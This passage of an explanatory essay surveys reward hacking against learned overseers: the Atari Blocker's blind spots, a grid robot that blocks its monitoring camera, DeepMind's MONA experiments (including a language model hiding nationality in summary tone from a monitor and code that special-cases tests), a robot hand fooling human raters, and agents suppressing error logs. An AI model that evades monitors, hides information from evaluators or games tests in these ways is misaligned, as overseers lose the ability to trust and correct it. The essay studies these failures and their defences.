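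The oversight worked in Space Invaders partly because the researchers noticed a gap in their data. After the overseer stopped the agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. The overseer would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect enough examples involving the other two barriers, so the researchers started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. They could do this because they knew where the remaining dangers were, whereas in Road Runner nobody had thought of the top right corner.

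### When 1% becomes nearly 100%

Suppose a game has 100 places where the agent can die, and in ordinary play it meets danger equally often in each. One recogniser misses 1% of dangers at random. Another catches every danger in 99 of the places and none in the other, the top right corner. Both miss 1% of dangers on average, so a test of overall accuracy on ordinary play would rate them equally good.

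Now let a death that the recogniser misses earn the agent 10 points, while an attempt that it blocks costs 10. If the misses are random, an attempt to die scores

(0.01 × 10) − (0.99 × 10) = −9.8

on average in every place, and the agent learns to stay alive. If all the misses are in the corner, an attempt scores +10 there and −10 everywhere else.

The agent begins by choosing among the places at random, so the odds that it picks the corner are 1 to 99. If each round of training doubles those odds, they reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, and 56% of the agent's attempts happen in the corner. After 14 rounds, over 99% do. The recogniser is as good as it was before, but it now misses nearly every danger the agent meets.

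A recogniser with a tenth of the error would not help much. If the agent had 1,000 places to choose from and the recogniser failed in only one, the odds of the agent trying that place would start at 1 to 999, and it would make more than half its attempts there after ten rounds instead of seven. The agent would first have to find the place by chance, which would take about ten times as many random tries, but a training run can last for tens of millions of frames.

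Real networks tend to resemble the recogniser with the blind corner. Once trained, a network like the Blocker always gives the same answer to the same image, so an agent that gets past it once can often do so again in the same way. The important measure is how often the network fails in situations that the agent can reach and benefit from. High average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because people usually measure it on situations that nobody was trying to exploit.

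*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes this argument more generally, about any system that learns with the help of another trained model. It rates the risk of exploitation as high when the system earns reward from that model's judgement, and lower when the system only imitates examples, because imitation gives it little incentive to look for the model's mistakes. The article acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

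### Image generators and their scorers

The Blocker might have failed because it was a small network, even for 2017, but recent experiments with image generators suggest that larger networks have similar weaknesses. The Atari agent could only move a figure around a screen, whereas an image generator controls every pixel its evaluator receives.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several learned scorers. One was Grounding DINO, an object detector, which rewarded pictures for containing the objects the user had asked for. The detector's scores rose steadily, while separate measures of visual quality and human preference fell. The pictures included misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

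The team then assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one visibly flawed picture for the same request. The detector scored the clean picture higher in 46 pairs, the flawed one higher in 13, and both equally in 143. In those 143 pairs, a generator trained on the detector's scores would have had no incentive to avoid the flaw. A scorer trained on human preferences did little better than chance, favouring the clean picture in 108 pairs and the flawed one in 94.

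This is only partly the same failure as in Road Runner. A detector may be right that a picture contains a racket even if the racket is bent, in which case the problem is that the reward covers too little, not that the detector is faulty. The damage was also uneven, since training on the detector raised the realism score on WISE, a benchmark for image generators, from 0.355 to 0.41. The score reached 0.555 when Hong and colleagues added a scorer built from about 200 examples to recognise visible flaws. That scorer still gave the flawed picture the higher score in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could exploit such errors.

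A second score does not always expose the problem. *GDRO* (2026) reports a case in which image quality fell while the generator's score for producing the right objects rose. A separate measure of how well the picture matched the request also rose, because the requests described only the objects and losing detail elsewhere did not lower the score. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) observes that reward hacking gets worse as optimization continues, so it compares training methods at the point where they reach the same reward.

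He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, explain that learned scorers are accurate only on pictures like those they were trained on, and training can quickly push a generator to make pictures outside that range. Their fix compares each picture's rank under the scorer used for training with its rank under two others. If the first rank is suspiciously high compared with the others, the training algorithm penalizes the generator for departing from an earlier version of itself. In their tests, applying this penalty to roughly the most suspicious 10% of pictures was enough to prevent reward hacking.

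The method can't flag a flaw that all three scorers miss. Aesthetic Score, one of the two extra scorers, scored the flawed picture higher in 118 of the 202 pairs that Hong and colleagues assembled. It may still help to spot disagreement, but it is a poor measure of whether a picture is physically plausible. As of August 2026, *PAST* (2026) still described reward hacking in this kind of training as unresolved.

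### Keeping the overseer up to date

The Road Runner agent went on learning for millions of frames after the Blocker had stopped. The obvious remedy is to bring the person back to label the new situations, but that can take an enormous amount of time. Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost as

time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, labelling took 0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. There were few frames per catastrophe because an untrained agent often entered the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 frames. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided the zone, they would have needed about 110 days of labelling to teach the Blocker the same simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might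 take 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, they estimated that labelling would take a year or more.

The person could rest while the agent stays in familiar territory and return when it reaches somewhere new. But then another program has to detect what is new, and Saunders and colleagues point out that it must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. An agent could exploit that program's blind spots in the same way as the Blocker's.

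*UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training physical robots, lets the overseer keep learning instead. The overseer is a second agent that learns alongside the robot's policy and decides when to take control, what correction to make and when to hand control back. A person can override both. The overseer can therefore adapt as the robot's behaviour changes, but it still has to learn to recognise each new danger before the robot does harm.

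Other researchers have tried to make the blocking more cautious. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a range for how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, and allows only behaviour that is safe across the whole range. Under stated assumptions, this gives a high-confidence guarantee of safety during and after training. In the paper's experiments, blockers using a single best estimate sometimes let the agent violate the safety requirement. The guarantee covers only uncertainty about what an action will do, so it would not protect an agent whose overseer misreads the screen.

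## A box-pushing agent that blocks the camera that scores it

The Road Runner agent exploited an overseer that misread the screen. An overseer that never misreads anything can also fail if the agent blocks its view. In *A toy model of the control problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) described a robot that does this by pushing a block in front of a camera. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had suggested building such a model so that people could analyse the control of AI systems without loaded words such as "autonomy" and "consciousness".

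### Armstrong's grid

The robot moves around a grid and can push blocks. *DQN agent in toy control problem*, a browser version of the model, has a grid of 5 by 7 squares and six blocks. The hole is in the bottom right corner. A camera in the bottom left corner points along the bottom row at the hole. The programmer wants the robot to push one block into the hole and stop, so a second program monitors the camera feed and turns the robot off as soon as it detects a block there.

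Armstrong apparently began with a reward of 1 point per block, and a reader asked why anyone would write such a reward when only one block was wanted. In the revised version, the robot can earn only 1 point in total, minus a tiny penalty for each move. Each block in the hole has a 0.99 probability of earning the point. With two blocks the probability rises to 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and with six it is 1 − 0.01⁶, so every extra block helps a little. The sixth block adds less than one ten-billionth of a point, so the robot will push it only if the penalty for the extra moves is even smaller. The second block adds 0.0099, which is a more believable reason for the robot to keep pushing.

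The camera would normally stop the robot after one block. The robot therefore pushes a block onto the bottom row, between the camera and the hole, and pushes the other five into the hole unseen. Then it pushes in the block that was hiding the hole. The camera now shows a block in the hole for the first time, and the second program turns the robot off.

The camera limits the robot's score by ending the attempt, but it does not award the points. The robot blocks it for the same reason that the delivery robot might avoid triggering a rule that would stop it. A reward based on the robot's beliefs would not remove the incentive, because the extra blocks really are in the hole.

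One reader proposed turning the robot off whenever something obstructs the camera's view. That would defeat this plan, but it would also end a legitimate attempt in which the robot pushed its one block along the bottom row. The designers would still have to think of the obstruction before the robot found it.

### How far ahead the robot has to look

Blocking the camera uses up moves, and the extra reward comes much later, so a robot that looks only a few moves ahead has no reason to do it. In a later post, *Toy model of the AI control problem: animated version*, Armstrong programmed a simplified grid and varied how far ahead the robot looked. His program keeps a table of the expected reward for each possible move in each position. Each pass through the table extends these estimates by one move, so the number of passes determines how far ahead the robot looks.

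| Planning depth | What the robot does |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes quickly, which limits its losses |
| 6 | Pushes one box into the hole, and the camera stops it |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and pushes in every box by the most efficient route |

The robot does not try to block the camera until its planning depth reaches 17. Anyone who tested it at depth 10 would have concluded that the camera worked, but the same camera and reward would have failed with a robot that planned further ahead.

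Armstrong points out that an agent without a model of its surroundings could learn to block the camera by trial and error. A reader replied that somebody would surely notice before the agent learned to push in all six blocks. That seems likely for a small grid on a screen, but someone would have to be watching by some means other than the blocked camera.

Even a robot with little freedom of action can get the same result. In another variation, the planner only chooses which block a simple robot should push next. It chooses one that will pass in front of the camera, then switches to a different block once the first is blocking the view.

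### Camera Dropbox

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained agents on Camera Dropbox, a smaller version of the grid. The board has 4 by 4 squares and two boxes. The hole is in the bottom left corner, and the camera looks along the bottom row from the right. An attempt lasts at most 50 moves and ends early if the camera sees a box enter the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for each move. Another measure, hidden from the agent, awards 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

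Suppose an agent needs 6 moves to push in one box, and 17 to block the camera and push in both. These numbers are two of the depths in Armstrong's table, used here for illustration. With a penalty of 0.01 per move, pushing in one box scores 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and blocking the camera to push in both scores 2 − 0.17 = 1.83, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera. A penalty above about 0.09 per move would reverse the order, because the second plan takes 11 extra moves to gain one extra point. However, the designers could choose that penalty only if they knew how many moves the second plan took.

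Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. The term applies when a high score requires at least two steps, neither of which is enough by itself. Blocking the camera with a box earns nothing unless the agent then pushes in a second box, which it can't do until the camera is blocked.

### A forecast in place of later rewards

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximize its immediate reward plus all the later rewards it can expect. In state *sᵢ*, a MONA agent instead learns to choose the action *aᵢ* that maximizes

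rᴵ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) + rᴬ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. After each action, the overseer estimates how useful it will be for the rest of the task, without looking at what the agent goes on to achieve. The training algorithm adds this estimate to the immediate reward and treats the action as if it were a complete attempt. Rewards from later steps therefore never reinforce it. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only by taking a series of steps that each looked useful to the overseer.

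The researchers simulated the overseer on the grid. They calculated the best policy for the hidden measure, a policy that pushes in one box, and used the value of each position under that policy as the forecast. In the example, a move towards the honest solution leaves 5 more moves, so the forecast is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Subtracting 0.01 for the move itself gives a score of 0.94. A first move towards blocking the camera leaves the honest solution 7 moves away, so it scores 0.93 − 0.01 = 0.92. Neither score includes the point for the second box, 16 moves later. The agent takes the honest move, and similar comparisons at the next positions lead it to the hole.

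Pushing a box in front of the camera is no better. The overseer's forecast still assumes that the agent will deliver one box, so the forecast never exceeds 1, and blocking the camera does not raise it.

MONA removes the agent's reason to set up the trick, but not its reason to complete it. Suppose the agent has put one box into the hole unseen, and the box that hid the hole from the camera is one push away from it. The visible reward gives 1 point immediately for that push, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead will make it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may reach such a position by accident, but argue that this is much less dangerous than training that actively searches for the whole plan.

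The MONA paper also analyses the method with causal diagrams like those Everitt and colleagues used for input tampering. It proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of these.

### What the agents learned

Farquhar and colleagues first calculated policies with a table, as Armstrong had. With a good forecast, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed one box into the hole, while agents that looked many steps ahead blocked the camera.

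They then trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, ten times with ordinary rewards and ten times with MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data they released:

| Behaviour at the end of training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
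| Puts in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Fails at the task | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The contrast is large, but these agents had a nearly ideal overseer. Its forecasts came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, and anyone who had that policy could have used it instead. The experiment shows that a short horizon removes the incentive to block the camera when the forecasts are good, but not how easily people could produce such forecasts for a harder task.

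MONA might have worked only because the agents never discovered the trick. To check this, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent stopped blocking the camera and learned to deliver one box in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, as well as what the agent happens to try. The researchers ran this test three times and plotted the best run, but report that all three behaved similarly.

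### Choosing the horizon

Designers can choose a horizon between a single step and the whole attempt. On the grid, the agent becomes more likely to block the camera as the horizon grows. But if the forecast is poor, a very short horizon may leave the agent unable to deliver even one box.

The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the forecasts. With noisier forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera. When they removed the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it was less prone to hacking than an agent with very noisy forecasts.

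A safe horizon also depends on how hard the trick is. In another version of the grid, the agent had four partly transparent boxes and needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it learned to hack. Outside an experiment, designers won't know how many steps the easiest trick takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate.

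The researchers could not prove that a shorter horizon is always safer, or that a longer one always earns more. In an example they built to show this, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91.

### Why the overseer must not look at the outcome

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether an overseer is more reliable when it can see what an action led to. They used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in a simulated loan office. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

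The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than finances alone would allow, although the monitor almost never found a mention of nationality. It had learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones and to use that tone in its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and left the other details unchanged, its performance fell sharply. A model trained with MONA scored roughly as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance.

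The researchers then based the approval on an outcome by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and scoring the summary on the copy's decision. The model again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen copy, even though it was still trained to optimize only one step ahead.

On the grid, blocking the camera would also earn approval if the overseer judged the first move by playing out the attempt and counting boxes, because it leads to a second box. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues rank forms of approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest form, the overseer judges whether an action would help it carry out its own plan. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole attempt and passes back the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

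The original paper suggested prediction markets, in which traders bet on what will happen, as a possible source of approval, but warned that traders might foresee a high score without telling the overseer that it came from a trick. The follow-up, *MONA: Three Month Later*, ruled out basing approval on a highly accurate predictor of that kind. The team wants a trusted person to be able to understand why an action should help.

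### The cost, and steps that only look good

A MONA agent will almost always earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximize it over the whole attempt. On the grid, it gives up a second point that it wasn't meant to earn. On other tasks, it could miss a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers think MONA would struggle to find AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol.

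The agent can still outperform its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects the value of an expert's policy, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert, because at every step it can choose a better action than the expert would. In early 2025 the researchers nonetheless advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They thought developers should first improve their monitoring, and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose mistakes people could no longer detect.

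The method also relies on the overseer's judgement of each step, and people can be fooled, as they were by a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah presented the method in a blog post, a reader objected that training would exploit the judges and produce actions that looked good but were useless in the real world.

Shah replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book". But the overseer would then see the wrong page, should approve going back, and would be unlikely to repeat the mistake straight away. Shah expected the agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful. He would also let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page a click opens.

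This answer is reasonable if the overseer is a person who occasionally slips up while overseeing a fairly weak agent, which is the case Shah thought the reader meant. It is less convincing if the overseer is a trained model with a lasting blind spot, like the Road Runner Blocker.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not prevent one-step hacks. In a programming task, their agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. They argue that people can check a single step more easily than a long plan, and that designers can keep steps small enough to limit the damage. They concede that steps might have to be very short to be safe if an agent is far more capable than people, and that nobody knows how short. They also warn that every step of a harmful plan might look sensible to the overseer. An agent might also reason its way to an action that commits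 it to a long-term plan, although its training gave it no incentive to do so.

### A learned overseer in 2026

Heath reran the table-based version of Camera Dropbox but only read the original PPO results from the released files, so the rates of 91.5% and 0.0% still lack independent replication. His new experiments replaced the ideal forecast with one learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely to be part of a hack, and the difference between the two estimates became the agent's approval.

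In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, enough for only about 30 full-length attempts, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so this one may never have blocked the camera only because it had learned very little. Most of his results also come from a single run of each configuration. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or learn which moves the classifiers overrate.

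## A robot hand that only appears to grasp the ball

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using people's judgements of short videos. Because people could judge only what the videos showed, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked as though it was grasping it.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case briefly, with an animation and an account of the repair. It does not report how many judgements people made, or how often the hand really grasped the ball before or after the repair. The researchers' technical paper explains the training method in detail but does not discuss the grasping task.

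### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the method for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily define. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, for example, took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip.

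Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more reward from a neural network called the reward model. A program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or says they can't tell. The reward model trains on all the choices collected so far.

The reward model gives a number to every step. Let R₁ and R₂ be the totals for two clips. The method assumes that a person prefers the first clip with probability

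P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the clips' totals are 2 and 0, the probability that the person prefers the first is about 88%. Only the difference between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log P over those choices. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

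The same formula shows what the reward model learns when people can't tell a grasp from a hover. The difference between the two clips' total rewards settles at the natural logarithm of the ratio of their votes. If people choose each clip half the time, the difference is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so hovering earns as much reward as grasping. If they choose the hovering clip 60% of the time, hovering earns about 0.4 more. Hovering is also easier, because the hand doesn't have to touch the ball.

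Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. This assumption suits occasional slips, which favour neither clip. But a misleading camera angle pushes everyone towards the same wrong answer, and collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model fit that answer more closely.

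In the paper's simulated robot tasks, people watched video, but the reward model received the simulator's measurements and the agent's actions. If the grasping task worked the same way, the reward model had the information to distinguish a grasp from a hover, but people's choices didn't train it to do so. The researchers had already run into a milder version of this problem when they removed the penalties for large motor forces from the robot tasks' standard reward functions, because people can't see force in a video.

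### One camera and no depth

In a camera image, an object that is *x* to the side of the camera's axis and *z* away from the camera appears at a position proportional to *x*/*z*, so everything along one line of sight lands on the same spot. Suppose the ball is 100 cm from the camera and the hand stops 10 cm short of it, on the same line of sight. The hand appears exactly where the ball is, and only about 11% larger than if it had reached the ball. Someone who watches an unfamiliar hand for a second or two is unlikely to notice the difference. A camera at the side would show the 10 cm gap.

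The hand presumably found this position by chance, as the boat in CoastRunners found its lagoon. The hand hid only its distance from the ball, whereas the box-pushing robot in Armstrong's grid hid the hole from its camera.

OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The training method stayed the same. OpenAI presented the lines as a solution to this particular problem, and could add them only after someone had noticed the trick.

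Krakovna and colleagues note that further feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a reward model. Christiano and colleagues found evidence for this in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward model only on comparisons from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played extremely long rallies. Comparisons of its later behaviour would have exposed the fault. But further feedback helps only if people can see what is wrong, and more clips of the hand from the same camera would have produced more votes for hovering.

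### When evaluators see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this kind of training rewards when evaluators have incomplete information. It cites the robot hand as an early case but is mainly about language models, which developers also train on human preferences and which increasingly do work that users don't see.

Let *s* be the full history of an attempt and G(*s*) its true value. The evaluator sees only O(*s*), such as a video or a log, and judges how likely each possible history is given that observation. The apparent value, G_obs(*s*), is the average of G over those histories, weighted by these probabilities. For a policy π, J(π) is the average true value of its attempts and J_obs(π) is their average apparent value. With unlimited comparisons, standard training favours the policy with the highest J_obs.

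An evaluator can err in two directions. The overestimation error of an attempt is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference policy.
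- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J than the reference policy.

Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

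Their main theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation. It also assumes that evaluators choose between attempts according to the formula above, using the values they expect given their beliefs, and that the training method treats the evaluators as though they had seen everything. The theorem compares a truly optimal policy that does not have the highest J_obs with a policy that has the highest J_obs but is not truly optimal. Under these assumptions, the second policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first.

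The result follows because, for any policy, J_obs equals J plus the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the first, so its overestimation error minus its underestimation error must be larger. Either its overestimation error is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, which is overjustification.

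The theorem does not quantify how much true value is lost. It also assumes an idealised evaluator. Real people don't follow the formula exactly or form beliefs about every detail of a complex history. Lang and colleagues consider the formula an optimistic assumption and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### Two ways to install software

In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 point for installing graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. It earns another 10 points if the installation succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can log errors normally or add a command that suppresses them. Evaluators dislike hidden errors, so the agent loses 1 more point if it hides a failure. Suppose half of all attempts succeed.

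| Policy | If CUDA installs | If it fails | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log errors: true value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Log errors: apparent value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Hide errors: true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Hide errors: apparent value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had installed them and stopped, which is worth 1 point. An evaluator who thinks the two explanations are equally likely would value the attempt at (−5 + 1)/2 = −2. Hiding errors therefore looks one point better than logging them, although it is actually half a point worse. Its average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with 0 for logging errors, so this is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues trained an agent on choices from a simulated evaluator with these beliefs, and it learned to hide errors.

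A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. Once the evaluator is more than five-sixths sure that a missing message means a hidden failure, logging errors looks better. But suspicion can also lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose only 10% of installations succeed and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1 point, but the evaluator values this at −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so training favours it. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to avoid looking dishonest, which is overjustification.

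A more suspicious evaluator would not have fixed the problem with the robot hand. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 point, and the hand succeeds on 60% of real attempts and visibly misses on the rest. When the ball seems to be in the hand, the evaluator assigns probability *b* to a real grasp. Hovering then appears to be worth *b* every time, while a real attempt appears to be worth 0.6*b* on average, so hovering scores higher unless *b* is zero. A hidden installation failure looks like an agent that stopped early, but a hovering hand looks like a successful grasp, so doubting the image lowers the score for hovering and real grasps alike. The white lines worked because they made a hovering hand look different from a real grasp.

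Developers could also build the evaluator's beliefs into the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests in which standard training had failed, and it led to the best policy in three. The exception was the case in the table, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs, developers couldn't tell from the evaluator's choices how much the evaluator values a successful installation with errors suppressed compared with one without.

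### Vision-language models as judges

Many researchers now replace the person with a vision-language model, which takes a video of the robot and a written instruction and returns a score. *RoboReward* (2026) describes such a model with 8 billion parameters. Training a real robot arm with its scores closed much of the gap to training with rewards from a person. *Large Reward Models* (2026) reports improvements on four real-world tasks with a similar approach.

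These judges have weaknesses that a person might not. *MARVL* (2026) lists poor understanding of spatial relations, insensitivity to progress, and misread instructions among the main limits of vision-language rewards. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examines how the score for a single recording can change when someone rewords the instruction.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot on a nut-assembly task with rewards only from Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model. Over five training runs, the rewards rose, but the robot never completed the task. Qwen3-VL often classified the task as complete too early, for instance when the robot had only picked something up. In a can-moving task, it made this error in 26.1% of clips in which the robot had not yet finished.

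Their repair changes only the instruction. They cut a few expert demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, and a second model repeatedly rewrites the instruction to reduce the judge's errors on those clips. For the can task, false acceptances fell to zero, but the judge also began to reject 31.2% of real successes. The rewritten instructions could be odd, and one described a blue stick as red, apparently because it looked red to the model. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a success test the researchers defined by hand.

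The unfinished clips all came from experts who were on their way to completing the task. The judge learned from them not to accept a task before it was finished, but none of them showed a failure that looked like success. A judge could reject every such clip and still mistake a hand hovering in front of a ball for one grasping it.

### The wrong drawer

The most detailed recent experiment found a policy that exploited its judge while getting better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The judge, a reward model for robots called Robometer, estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt. For comparison, the team trained other copies of the policy on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. They ran each kind of training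 five times and tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

They then ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a physical arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
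| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, other drawers reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The wrong-drawer columns count only attempts in which the robot failed to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer raised both success and wrong-drawer failures, while training on the simulator's record raised only success. The 8-billion-parameter RoboReward model had a similar effect to Robometer. On the real arm, the estimated difference in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the simulator's record is 14.2 percentage points, but the margin of error is 10 or 11 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

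Two common checks would have missed the problem. The first is whether success rises during training, which it did. The second is how well the judge separates successes from failures. Given one of each from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time, but most of the failures were easy to recognise because they achieved very little. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

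Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalizes a policy for moving too far from where it started. Each kind of outcome changes in frequency according to

new frequency ∝ old frequency × average of exp(*r*/β),

where *r* is the judge's score and a smaller β means stronger training. At first, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received the average score for its kind, training with β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to about 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%. Both would grow at the expense of attempts that achieved little. The judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer for this to happen.

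The team tested the explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted that Robometer would reinforce stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. The rate of decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than if they had fitted it to the results afterwards.

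Unlike the hand's exploit, the drawer exploit did not depend on the viewpoint. The frames showed which drawer had opened, but Robometer failed to connect it with the instruction. When the researchers named the upper drawer instead, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Depth cues or a second camera would probably not have helped.

Their fix changes the images the judge receives. After each simulated attempt, a program copies the final scene, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and redraws the frames. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the new frames show that drawer back where it started, so the attempt earns little. The last row of the table gives the results. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

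Resetting objects in this way requires a simulator. Developers who train on real robots can still look for the problem in advance. They can have people label a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, then check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. This check predicted correctly in all nine of the team's comparisons, seven of them made before training. But someone must first think of the failure and be able to recognise it on video. People labelling clips of the robot hand from its original camera would have counted many of the hovering attempts as successes.

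## A game player that hallucinates its goal

An agent can fool a program with false evidence, just as the hovering robot hand fooled people. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack. The Oracle is somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels, but the agent almost never went past the first. Instead, it ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until the game displayed a nearby creature as the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

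Klissarov and colleagues report a success rate of about 30%. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40% without explaining the difference. Either rate looked like a breakthrough because no earlier agent had made meaningful progress on the task without learning from expert play.

### Turning game messages into a reward

The agent gets 50 points for reaching the Oracle and nothing before that. Like a reward for winning NetHack, this gives an untrained agent nothing to learn from, so Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward based on the preferences of Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

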